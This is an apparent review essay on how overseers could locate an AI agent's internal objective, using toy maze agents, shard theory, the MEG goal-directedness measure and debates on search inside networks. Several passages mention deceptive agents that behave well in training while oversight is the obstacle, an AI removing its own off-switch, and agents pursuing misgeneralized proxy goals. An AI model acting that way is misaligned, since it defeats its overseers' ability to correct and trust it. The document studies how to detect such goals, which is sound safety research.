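If a thermostat has a dial, the target temperature is an input, and the weights contain only a rule for matching the room to the dial. An overseer who studied only the weights would never learn that today's target is 20 degrees.

In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Jose suggests that an agent might store only a pointer to something in its environment that determines what it pursues, rather than an objective itself. An overseer would then have to find the pointer, establish what it points to, and work out how the agent uses it. Jose doubts that this would be much harder than finding a stored objective, but he expects it to need different methods. He had been trying to locate an objective by training an agent on a new reward and examining how its weights changed. That method would reveal little about the thermostat with the dial, because its target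 can change while its weights stay the same.

Agents built on language models resemble this thermostat because they receive their task in a prompt, but the prompt may not be the only source of their goals. Arghal and colleagues gave their agent grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). They conjecture that the instruction competes with an association, learned in training, between keys and progress in games. If so, an overseer would have to detect both the prompt's effect on the agent and a tendency in the weights that does not appear in the prompt.

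Rajcic and Søgaard claim more generally that an agent's goal may depend partly on facts outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its internals would contain "yellow", and it would be a fact about the maze that the yellow thing is cheese.

This is a good reason not to expect to find the word "cheese" anywhere in the network. It matters less to an overseer, who mainly wants to know what the mouse will do next. Finding "yellow" is more useful, because the overseer can then predict that the mouse will also go to a yellow gem. The overseer can find the missing facts about the maze by looking at it.

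### Many drives instead of one objective

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory to explain how people and other learning systems acquire values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, when someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, their brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this produces a "friendship" shard. Pope and Turner picture active shards as bidding for plans, so a child's juice shard bids for plans that the child expects to end in juice.

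The theory also applies to AI. The introduction to an AXRP podcast interview with Pope (2023) raises the question of whether superhuman AI will coherently optimise a single utility function or have a mishmash of desires that depend on context.

An invented mouse with two drives shows what this would mean for detection. Its corner drive always bids 5. Its cheese drive bids 10 minus the distance to the cheese, but only when the cheese is within 10 squares. When the cheese is 3 squares away, the cheese drive wins 7 to 5. When the cheese is 8 squares away, it loses 2 to 5. In a maze where the cheese is 15 squares away, the cheese drive is inactive, so an overseer who examined activations only in such mazes would never see it.

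"Choose the plan with the higher bid" is still a criterion, so the mouse has an internal objective under Colognese and Jose's definition, but it has no single target outcome. To describe correctly what the mouse is trying to do, we would have to list its drives and specify when each one determines its choice.

The network that Mini and colleagues studied is some evidence for this picture, since three distances in the maze predicted most of its choices between the cheese and the corner. On its own, this doesn't rule out a single objective, because a mouse that valued both places and discounted delayed rewards would also make choices that depended on distance.

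A mouse that planned by weighing two rewards should care about the number of steps to the cheese, but the real network also responded to its straight-line distance from the cheese. Mini and colleagues found mostly the same pattern in over a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions. This behavior looks more like a drive triggered by seeing nearby cheese than like planning. The evidence is statistical, though, and the three distances leave more than a sixth of the choices unexplained.

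Jose accepts that small models may be collections of context-dependent rules with no explicit objective. He finds it plausible but not certain that any model capable of long-term deceptive planning would need an internal objective. A commenter on his post thought agents were unlikely to learn a single objective, and expected explicit objectives to be useful only to a model that already has some kind of search process. If both are right, the clearest objectives may be in the most capable agents, and the small networks that are easiest to study would be poor places to practice finding objectives.

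El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found brain cells in mice that track how far the animal has progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. An artificial agent that worked like this would still have internal target information, since tracking its progress would help it tell good moves from bad ones. But an overseer might learn only how close the agent was to its goal, and not what the goal was.

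### Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone could predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $\mathcal{U}$ (a score for outcomes) than by guessing at random:

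$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information that decision $D$ depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ contains predictions of how an agent pursuing $\mathcal{U}$ would behave at different levels of competence. For each achievable level of expected utility, the set includes the most random policy that reaches that level, to keep assumptions beyond the goal to a minimum. MEG uses whichever of these policies predicts the agent best.

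MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The best prediction in $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$ also gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, so, using natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log\tfrac{1}{2} = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

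A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

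When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest MEG over a class of candidates. The best-scoring candidate can differ from the goal that produced the policy, as an experiment in a grid world called CliffWorld shows. The researchers enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and computed an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better. If an agent planned with the wider reward, its internal criterion would cover all four squares, but the utility function that best predicted its behaviour would cover fewer.

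MEG depends only on the agent's policy and its environment, so the original thermostat and the rescaled one must get the same score. So must the maze planner and a giant table that lists the planner's move for every possible maze. On this view, an agent can have a goal even if nothing inside it resembles one, so an overseer who finds no objective inside the agent can't conclude that it has no goal.

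Being free to choose what to measure also creates problems. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. We would therefore learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. An agent's score may also be misleadingly low if it is pursuing something that the chosen utility functions leave out. Finally, a utility function that fits in one environment may not fit in another.

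MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse engineering a network might show which variables it is goal-directed towards, with results that hold in new environments. They also hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input, but they consider behavioural methods more tractable for now.

### Objectives in a model of the agent

A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* suggested to Jose a way to keep the idea of an objective without assuming that the network contains a matching part. Researchers would build an abstract model of the agent in its environment and use interpretability to connect that model, which may include objectives, to the network's parameters. They could then estimate a quantity in the abstract model from the network's internals, or translate a desired change in the abstract model into an edit to the network. Jose broadly agreed,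 and said his mistake had been thinking his own abstract model was already good enough.

For the maze network, the abstract model might be a mouse with a cheese drive and a corner drive whose strengths depend on distance. It would be enough if researchers could estimate these strengths from activations, use them to predict the mouse's choices in new mazes, and weaken the corner drive with an edit that left the mouse's maze-solving intact, even if the network had no separate component for each drive. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they are open to using such measures as practical heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

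This approach can produce a model that is useful in familiar situations but fails in new ones. The same commenter argued that someone who studied our ancestors in their original environment might have inferred that people want nutritious food, and would not have predicted the invention of Doritos. Researchers could make the same mistake with an AI agent if their abstract model gives it a goal that matches its real criterion only in the cases they have seen.

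## Properties that could tell an objective from other internal structure

A researcher with a definition of an internal objective still has to recognise one among a network's weights and activations. Besides its objective, an agent uses much other information to choose its actions, including its beliefs about its surroundings and its expectations about other agents. Colognese and Jose plan to list the properties that objectives have, refine the list by argument and experiment, and then scan networks for structures that have all of them.

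Every objective has the necessary properties, so a researcher can rule out anything that lacks one. A property is sufficient if only objectives have it, so finding it confirms a candidate. For example, affecting the mouse's moves is necessary, because a criterion that never affected a move would not be a criterion. It isn't sufficient, because the walls affect the mouse's moves too. Several necessary properties can be sufficient together if nothing except an objective has all of them. Colognese and Jose hope to find such a combination.

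Ruling out a candidate is only as reliable as the test for the property. Arghal and colleagues could read their language model's representation of the grid from a single layer at certain positions in the prompt, but replacing one layer's activations at those positions had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, at other positions. Someone who had tried only the single-layer edit might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the information.

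### Information about the target, and its use

Colognese and Jose start with three properties of an objective: it carries information about the target, some of this information is about the present situation (runtime information), and the action-selection mechanism uses it.

Colognese argues in *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* that every agent must have information about its target. But many things besides objectives carry the same information. The image of the maze shows where the cheese is before the network has computed anything. If the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training, anything that tracks that corner also tracks the cheese. An overseer who doesn't yet know the target can only check whether a candidate carries information about something the agent might be pursuing, and a representation of a gem that the mouse ignores would pass that test.

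Colognese and Jose expect an objective to include runtime information because knowing what to pursue is not enough to choose an action in a complicated environment. An AI trying to remove its own off-switch would probably need to know where the switch is and how people are guarding it. They also expect the agent to represent this information in its own abstractions, the compressed concepts it has learned, because comparing plans pixel by pixel would be wasteful. If these abstractions correspond to recognisable features of the input, such as the position of the cheese, an overseer can look for activations that vary with those features.

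An agent can use its abstractions in two ways. To find cheese in a maze, it needs to know both what cheese looks like and where this piece is. It relies mostly on the location while it plans a route. It uses its knowledge of what cheese looks like less visibly, to determine which object's location to track. A search for runtime information is therefore likely to find the location first, although the appearance of cheese is better evidence of what the agent would pursue in another maze.

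An objective doesn't have to include runtime information about its target. Colognese's imaginary thermostat has a fixed target temperature, and its only runtime information is the current temperature of the room. The "top-right" mouse may not need runtime information about its target either, since the corner is in the same direction in every maze. Runtime information also doesn't distinguish an objective from an agent's model of its current surroundings, which consists entirely of such information. This property is mainly useful for finding the parts of an objective that are easiest to detect.

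Part of the definition of an objective is that the action-selection mechanism uses it. This rules out information about the ignored gem, but not information about the mouse's own position or the layout of the walls, which any mouse needs to choose a path.

Chalmers describes a similar division among philosophical theories of what an internal state represents. Some are based on what the state carries information about (upstream), and others on the processing and behaviour it drives (downstream). He reports that many philosophers doubt that either approach is complete by itself, because information-based theories handle abstract concepts poorly and use-based theories often leave several interpretations open. Colognese and Jose's list combines the two approaches, but this doesn't separate goals from beliefs. For example, the mouse's belief about the cheese's location carries information about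 the cheese and also affects the mouse's moves.

Colognese and Jose concede that their initial properties are rather weak and that the theory cannot yet distinguish objectives from other things the action-selection mechanism uses, such as information in the world model.

### Causing the outcome, and changing it cleanly

Colognese's toy agents suggest two stronger properties. One is that the objective is a cause of the outcome. In the thermostat with a target of 20 degrees, raising the size of both biases from 20 to 22 moves the switching point, so the room settles at 22 degrees.

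Anything that influences an action can also influence the outcome. For example, a thermometer that reads too low can do this, and so can an edit that subtracts 2 from the temperature reading inside the network. If we already require that an objective be used to choose actions, also requiring that it affect the outcome rules out few other structures.

The test is more informative when the agent can recover from mistakes. If a researcher makes a mouse with this ability believe that one corridor is blocked, it takes another and still reaches the star. If the researcher forces one wrong move, the mouse turns around. Most small changes to such an agent's beliefs and plans will therefore change its route but not its destination, so a change of destination is better evidence about the objective than a change of route.

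A more demanding property is that changing the objective changes where the agent ends up but leaves its knowledge and skill intact. Swapping the star's and the gem's weights in the maze planner does this. If we instead edit the mouse's belief about its own position, the mouse plans a route from a square it isn't on and walks into walls.

It is uncertain whether objectives in trained networks are this separable. In *Trying to isolate objectives*, Jose tried to separate an agent's objective from its abilities. He trained a network at length on one reward and then briefly on another, hoping that the second round would mostly change the objective because the network had already learned about its environment. He subtracted this change from the original weights, which he thought might make the agent avoid the second reward, and then briefly retrained the network to repair any lost skill. The agent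 did not visibly avoid the second reward. Jose concluded that he had been wrong to assume that reversing a change in the weights would reverse the objective. He also thought that the second round had changed the agent's policy along with any objective, and perhaps its world model too. In a network like this, any edit that changes the objective might also damage some skill. Requiring skill to stay fully intact would then rule out the real objective, so it would be better to compare how much each candidate edit damages skill.

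### Ranking outcomes

An agent that compares plans needs something that ranks their outcomes. In the maze planner, the evaluation function does this. A thermostat doesn't compare outcomes, so ranking them is a necessary property of an objective only in agents that plan.

A structure can rank outcomes without being the agent's objective. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave much higher scores to situations at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's score was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. The trained agent instead walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

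The critic helped train the actor, so it indirectly influenced everything the agent did, but the actor didn't use the critic's output to choose moves. A researcher who searched this network for a part that ranks outcomes could therefore find the critic, interpret it correctly, and still mispredict where the agent would go.

### Finding concepts by their shape

Searching for a ranking is difficult if nobody knows what the agent ranks highly. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires examples with known answers. A researcher probing for beliefs about a board game can get the answers by checking the board, but it isn't clear where they would come from when probing for goals, unless the researcher already has independent information about the system's goals.

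In a 2023 forum post, Kaarel Hänni proposed a way around this, which he calls finding concepts by their shape. The researcher writes down how a concept relates to itself or to other concepts, then searches the network for features that satisfy those relations. Hänni compares this with Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. If a theory says that electrons have charge, that charged things tickle and that electrons cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever makes those sentences as true as possible.

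Hänni's model for the approach is a 2022 method by Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt for finding what a language model treats as true. The method takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and looks for a feature $f$, with values between 0 and 1, that makes this quantity small:

$$\big[f(x^+) - (1 - f(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(f(x^+), f(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is small when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one value is near 0, which prevents the feature from giving 0.5 to everything. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$. The method uses no labels for which statements are true, yet the feature it finds correlates well with the truth.

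Other features can satisfy both conditions too. In the original experiments, one member of each pair ended in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a feature that only detected the word "Yes" would satisfy them perfectly. The researchers dealt with this by subtracting each group's average activations before they searched, which they could do because they had anticipated such a feature.

Hänni suggests several relations that might identify a utility, meaning a numerical value that an agent assigns to outcomes. One concerns gambles. If a gamble leads to outcome $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $B$, then its utility should be the weighted average:

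$$U(\text{gamble}) = p\,U(A) + (1-p)\,U(B)$$

For the maze planner, an even chance of ending 2 or 8 squares from the star should have a value of $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times (-8) = -5$. The researcher could also look for a feature that encodes which of two gambles the agent prefers, and require these preferences to be consistent. For example, an agent that prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ should prefer $A$ to $C$.

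Hänni points out that the expected value of any quantity satisfies these relations. For example, the mouse's expected distance from the ignored gem is also a weighted average, and it ranks gambles consistently. He suggests using prompts or extra training to make the model's utilities more prominent. This might help, but the researcher would still need evidence that the feature is related to the agent's choices.

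Another relation comes from search. If an agent considers several options and takes the best, then the value of its current situation should equal the highest value among those options:

$$V(\text{now}) = \max_i V(\text{option}_i)$$

An arbitrary quantity, such as distance from the gem, will not usually satisfy this relation, so it comes closer to identifying what the agent is maximising. However, the relation could also pick out the agent's model of someone else's search. Hänni proposed testing it on an agent that plays CoinRun.

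The most ambitious version would search for beliefs and goals together, using an explicit account of how they should combine to produce actions. Chalmers discusses a simple account of this kind, the belief-desire-action principle. Under this principle, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Hänni regards a joint search as a hyperoptimistic limit that would require a robust solution to decision theory.

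Hänni published the framework before any of the experiments he proposed for it had been run. The approach also needs a suitable set of features to search. If the set is too broad, strange combinations of activations may satisfy the relations by accident. The framework's main contribution to detecting objectives is turning properties such as "ranks outcomes" into equations that a researcher can test without already knowing the target.

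### Staying fixed when the means change

An agent's plans should change when its circumstances do, while the criterion that selects those plans stays the same. Colognese and Jose do not list this property. It is an inference from their definition and from the test for agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

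Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but there is ice, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse goes the way it chose with probability only 0.25, choosing right gives the cheese with probability 0.30 and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that knows about the ice should then switch to left. Its preferred direction has reversed, but it still values getting the cheese at 1 and missing it at 0.

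A candidate that reversed along with the ice, such as an internal signal for "go right", would be part of the plan rather than the objective. But many things that aren't objectives also stay fixed when the ice reverses, including the mouse's belief about where the cheese is.

Kenton and colleagues stress that the agent has to know about the change. A thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room will keep turning it on when the room is cold. Most trained policies are similar, because their weights no longer change and they may have no way to observe that their actions now have different effects. For such systems, Kenton and colleagues attribute agency to the system together with the process that created it, since a designer or a new round of training would have adapted the system to the change. To use this test on a finished network, a researcher therefore needs a change that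 the network can observe and has learned to handle, such as a newly blocked corridor. With a language model, the researcher might be able to describe the change in the prompt.

### Comparing the candidates in one maze

A more complicated maze shows how the properties work together. The mouse wants to reach a star behind a locked door, and it needs a key to open the door. It first plans a route to the key, then a route to the star. It can also see a gem but ignores it. A rat is heading for a blue square, and the mouse has to plan around the rat because the two can't pass each other in a corridor.

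The table shows whether the internal structure for each item has each property. "The valued star" includes both the star's encoded location and the weights that make this location matter to the mouse. The entries follow from how this imaginary agent works, not from an experiment.

| Candidate | Information about a possible target | Runtime information | Used to choose actions | Upstream of the outcome | Editing it redirects the agent, skills intact | Ranks outcomes | Fixed when the means change |
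|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valued star | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The mouse's position | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The walls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The ignored gem | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The key for the door | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | First stop only | Until the mouse has it | No |
| The next move | Partly | Yes | No, it is the result | Yes | No | No | No |
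| The rat's goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the rat | Yes |
| **Rows removed** | Position, walls | None | Gem, next move | Gem | Position, walls, gem, next move, rat's goal | Position, walls, gem, next move | Walls, key, next move |
| **Origin** | Colognese and Jose | Colognese and Jose | Colognese and Jose | Toy agents | Toy agents | Toy agents, Hänni | Inference from the definition |

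Colognese and Jose's three properties leave the star, the key and the rat's goal as candidates. Even this depends on reading "target" narrowly, as an object or place the mouse could be trying to reach. If a candidate only has to track some relevant feature of the maze, the mouse's position and the walls also remain, as Colognese and Jose's concession implies.

The rat's goal is the candidate most easily mistaken for the mouse's own objective. The mouse represents it as a goal, uses it in planning, and may represent which outcomes are better or worse for the rat. It also stays the same when a corridor closes. Only the editing test rules it out, because making the mouse believe that the rat wants something else changes the mouse's route but not its destination. This matters for language models, which have to represent the aims of users and of characters in a text, and may encode someone else's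 goal at least as clearly as their own.

The key can be clearly told apart from an objective only when the means change. If a researcher edits the mouse's first-stage target and watches only the first part of the run, the key looks just like an objective. To see the difference, the researcher has to open the door so that the mouse doesn't need the key, or follow the run to its end.

No single property distinguishes the star from every other candidate, but the editing test and the test with changed means do so together. Both tests require experiments on the agent, whereas information about the target can be read from recorded activations. The table assumes that each candidate is a separate structure. In a trained network, the same activations might encode both the star's location and the next move, and the researcher would then have to give one structure two sets of answers.

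### A new objective or a false belief

The row for the star combines the mouse's objective with its belief about where the star is, and an overseer needs to separate the two. In Colognese's simpler planner, suppose the star is at (5,7), the gem is at (8,1), and a researcher overwrites the encoded location of the star with (8,1). The mouse takes an efficient route to the gem's square because it is still trying to reach the star and is wrong about where it is. If the researcher had instead swapped the evaluation function's weights for the star and the gem, the mouse would behave the same way, but it would be trying to reach the gem.

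Moving the gem is one way to tell these cases apart. If the gem moves to (1,4) and the overwritten location stays at (8,1), the misinformed mouse still goes to (8,1), but the mouse with the exchanged weights goes to (1,4).

The researcher can also leave the gem where it is, remove the false location once the mouse arrives at (8,1), and let it look at the maze again. Under the original evaluation function, its position now scores

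$$V = -(|8-5| + |1-7|) = -9$$

so it sets off for the star. Under the exchanged weights, its position scores 0, and it stays. This reflects a general difference between beliefs and goals. When a belief doesn't match the world, evidence should change the belief. When a goal doesn't match the world, the agent tries to change the world.

The test with the moving gem could fail if the researcher continually copies the gem's location over the star's, because the mouse would then follow the gem wherever it goes. The researcher would then have to look at what else uses the edited information. Suppose the mouse also predicts the behaviour of a rat that wants the star. If the mouse now expects the rat to go to the gem, the edit has changed a belief. If it still correctly expects the rat to go to the star, the edit affects only the mouse's evaluation of its own plans.

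In that last case, the copying happens just before the evaluation function, and nothing else in the agent uses its result. The evaluation function itself is unchanged, but the agent will behave in every maze as if it wanted the gem, so an overseer could just as well count the copying step as part of the criterion. Assigning the step to the world model or to the objective changes only how we describe the agent, and neither choice leads to wrong predictions about it.

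All these tests work only on agents whose beliefs have more than one use or can change with new evidence. A simple network that maps each image directly to a move may have no such beliefs, so the question of whether an edit changed a belief or a goal may have no useful answer.

### Reaching and avoiding

To avoid the star, a mouse needs to know where it is just as accurately as a mouse that wants to reach it. The evaluation functions for the two mice are

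$$V_{\text{reach}} = -d, \qquad V_{\text{avoid}} = d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the mouse and the star. A probe that reads the star's location would work equally well on both.

Colognese and Jose acknowledge that their detection method is too coarse to distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese". The problem is much worse for a target like human flourishing, because an AI trying to prevent it might need as detailed a model of it as one trying to promote it. They suspect that telling such opposite objectives apart could be very difficult without watching the agent's behaviour or understanding in detail how it selects actions.

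Consistency between gambles can't distinguish a utility function from its negative, because if one satisfies Hänni's relation for gambles, so does the other. For example, if one plan ends 1 square from the star and another ends 7 squares away, an even gamble between them is worth $-4$ to the mouse that wants the star and 4 to the mouse that avoids it. Each value is the average of that mouse's utilities for the two plans.

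His relation for search can distinguish them. Suppose a researcher has found a feature equal to $-d$, which is $-1$ for the first plan and $-7$ for the second. If the feature's value for the agent's current situation is $-1$, the agent expects to take the option with the highest value and end up near the star. If it is $-7$, the agent expects to take the option with the lowest value. This works only if the network computes a value for the agent's current situation and the researcher can identify the options the agent is considering.

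A more direct test is to change the encoded location of the star and observe which way the choice changes. Suppose the star is at (5,7), and one plan ends at (5,6) and the other at (2,3). The mouse that wants the star chooses the plan ending at (5,6), and the mouse that avoids it chooses (2,3). Changing the encoded location to (2,2) swaps the distances, so that (5,6) is 7 squares away and (2,3) is 1 square away. The mouse that wants the star then switches to (2,3), and the mouse that avoids it switches to (5,6). Both react equally strongly, so the researcher has to record the direction of the reaction as well as its size.

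If the agent forms a plan before acting, an overseer could run this test by reading the plan and stopping the agent before it moves. The overseer would need to repeat the test in different situations, because an agent may approach something in one context and avoid it in another. For example, a mouse might want the star only when the rat is far away. It might also use the star as a landmark and head for the square next to it. To detect that, the overseer would have to find out which final position the mouse prefers, as well as whether it moves towards the star.

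### A means or an end

If a star is behind a locked door, a mouse that wants only the star will behave like one that wants both the star and the key, because both need the key to open the door. Arghal and colleagues' language model collected the key whenever a locked door blocked its path to the goal. This shows that the model can handle a task with an intermediate step, but not whether it wants keys for their own sake.

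Opening the door tests whether a mouse wants the key only to get through it. If so, the mouse should ignore the key unless it is on the way. The language model sometimes took the key even when there was no door, and examining its activations could help show whether it had a preference for keys or expected to need one. If the activations showed that it still expected a locked door, the detour would be a sensible way to pursue its original objective.

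Langosco and colleagues ran a related experiment in a game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

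*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly compares two goals in a similar game. The true goal rewards only chests, while the proxy goal also rewards keys. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish the goals, because an agent with either one should collect and use every key it can. An agent with the proxy goal would only collect keys somewhat earlier than is ideal. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the proxy goal should usually take long detours for surplus keys, which delay it in reaching the chests.

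These experiments also show that a goal's origin doesn't determine whether the agent now pursues it as a means or as an end. Keys were rewarding in training only because they opened chests. Langosco and colleagues think the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it found keys more often than it opened chests, and so got more frequent feedback from them. By the time of the test, the agent pursued keys whether or not they helped it open chests. An overseer should treat such a goal as an end in itself.

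Kenton and colleagues give a general form of this test. They call an agent's interest in a variable terminal if the agent would still adapt its policy to what determines that variable, even once the variable no longer affected anything else. In their ice example, the mouse cares where it ends up because that determines whether it gets the cheese. If it got the cheese wherever it went, it would stop adjusting to the ice unless it also liked the right-hand square. To apply the test to the key, the researcher would make the key unable to open anything and make sure the agent knows this.

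Another possible test is to offer the agent a different means to the same end. If a lever also opens the door and the lever is closer, a mouse that wants only the star should use the lever. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* described how such substitution could mislead an experimenter. Someone planning to get a banana might have neurons that reveal this plan, but rewiring them might not change what the person ultimately wants, because the rest of the brain could work around the change. If an edit to a supposed objective has only a brief effect before the agent finds another way to the same end, the edit probably changed a means rather than the objective.

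Jose replied that he expected instrumental goals to be harder to locate than final ones, because a deceptive agent's planning would plausibly centre on the objective it was really trying to achieve. But deceptive agents are also the hardest case for these tests. Such an agent behaves well in training as a means to something else, as the key is a means to the star, and human oversight is the obstacle that makes this behaviour useful. Removing oversight to see what the agent does next may be harmful, unlike opening a door in a maze. Pretending to remove it works only if the agent believes the pretence, so an overseer would need to change the agent's belief about whether anyone is watching, let it form a plan, and inspect the plan before it acts.

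## Finding the part of the network that selects actions

An objective is defined by its use in choosing actions, so an overseer can't confirm a candidate objective without some idea of which part of the network selects actions. Colognese and Jose had no method for finding this part of the maze network and assumed it was in the middle and later layers.

That assumption gives only a rough location. It also doesn't specify how the network selects actions, which matters because a search process and a set of learned rules would hold the objective in different places.

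### What search would look like inside a network

An explicit search, like that of Colognese's maze planner, proposes plans, predicts their outcomes, scores them and picks the best, so the objective is in the scoring step. A network that relies on learned rules might have none of these steps. For example, a mouse controlled by such a network could turn towards any cheese within a few squares, otherwise go up or right, and back out of dead ends. Each rule maps features of the maze directly to a move. The mouse's preference for cheese would be spread across the rules, and no activation would hold a score for a plan. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) take seriously the possibility that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are just large collections of such rules. They think only interpretability can settle the question.

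They describe a process that finds one solution among $2^N$ candidates as doing $N$ bits of optimisation, and ask where the bits come from. For example, choosing one route through ten two-way forks takes ten bits, because there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes. The mouse could score all of them, or it might notice that the star is behind a door reachable only by turning left at the first three forks. That constraint supplies three bits and leaves 128 routes to compare.

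Shortcuts like this make search harder to recognise. Strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and a network might likewise compare compressed descriptions that look nothing like plans. It might also search over constraints, such as threats it must counter, instead of over moves. A researcher who looked only for complete candidate plans would find none and could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search.

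The architecture also limits what a search can look like. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each output, so it can't run a search that needs more steps than that. Its layers usually don't share weights, so if a search scores outcomes at several stages, training has to build a separate evaluation function for each stage. An overseer might then find several slightly different evaluation functions, and editing one would leave the others unchanged.

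The objective should be easiest to separate out in a system that can search for many different things. Such a system can't have one target built into its search, so the target has to be an input. NicholasKees and janus point out that even a system trained on a single goal would benefit from working this way if it breaks problems into parts, because each part has its own target.

### Whether capable systems contain general-purpose search

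In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes aligning an AI by retargeting its search. The proposal depends on his assumption that advanced AI will contain a general-purpose search, which takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this assumption is probably false of the systems that matter. He considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by only weak arguments.

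Shah's other reason is efficiency. A model that can do $10^{15}$ calculations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to consider. This is a problem for detection as well as for retargeting. Suppose a mouse scores plans by how close to the cheese they end, but its learned rules only propose routes to the top-right corner. An overseer who found the scoring step would conclude that the mouse was pursuing the cheese, but the mouse would keep going to the corner.

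Wentworth objected that search doesn't have to mean listing plans and checking them. A\* search, a standard route-finding method, extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the length of the route so far and $h$ is an estimate of the distance remaining. The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising routes. Wentworth's point is that a system can generate heuristics by relaxing constraints, which means solving an easier version of the problem. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line. For a mouse at (2,3) and a star at (5,7), this gives $h = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. For a gem at (8,1), the same rule gives $h = \sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} \approx 6.3$. The heuristic suits the environment but works for any destination in it.

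Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole AI is a single search with one fixed goal. He saw no reason for training to keep that search general, since rules specific to the goal would make it faster. In the second, the AI has a search subroutine, and another part of the system decides which problems to give it. Shah thought the alignment problem would then lie mostly in that other part.

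Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, but expected the search to set many of its own subproblems. For example, someone planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. A search that calls itself on subproblems has to accept new targets. Retargeting would change only the outermost call, which starts all the others.

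Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have this design and that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to their training domains and to rely less on search.

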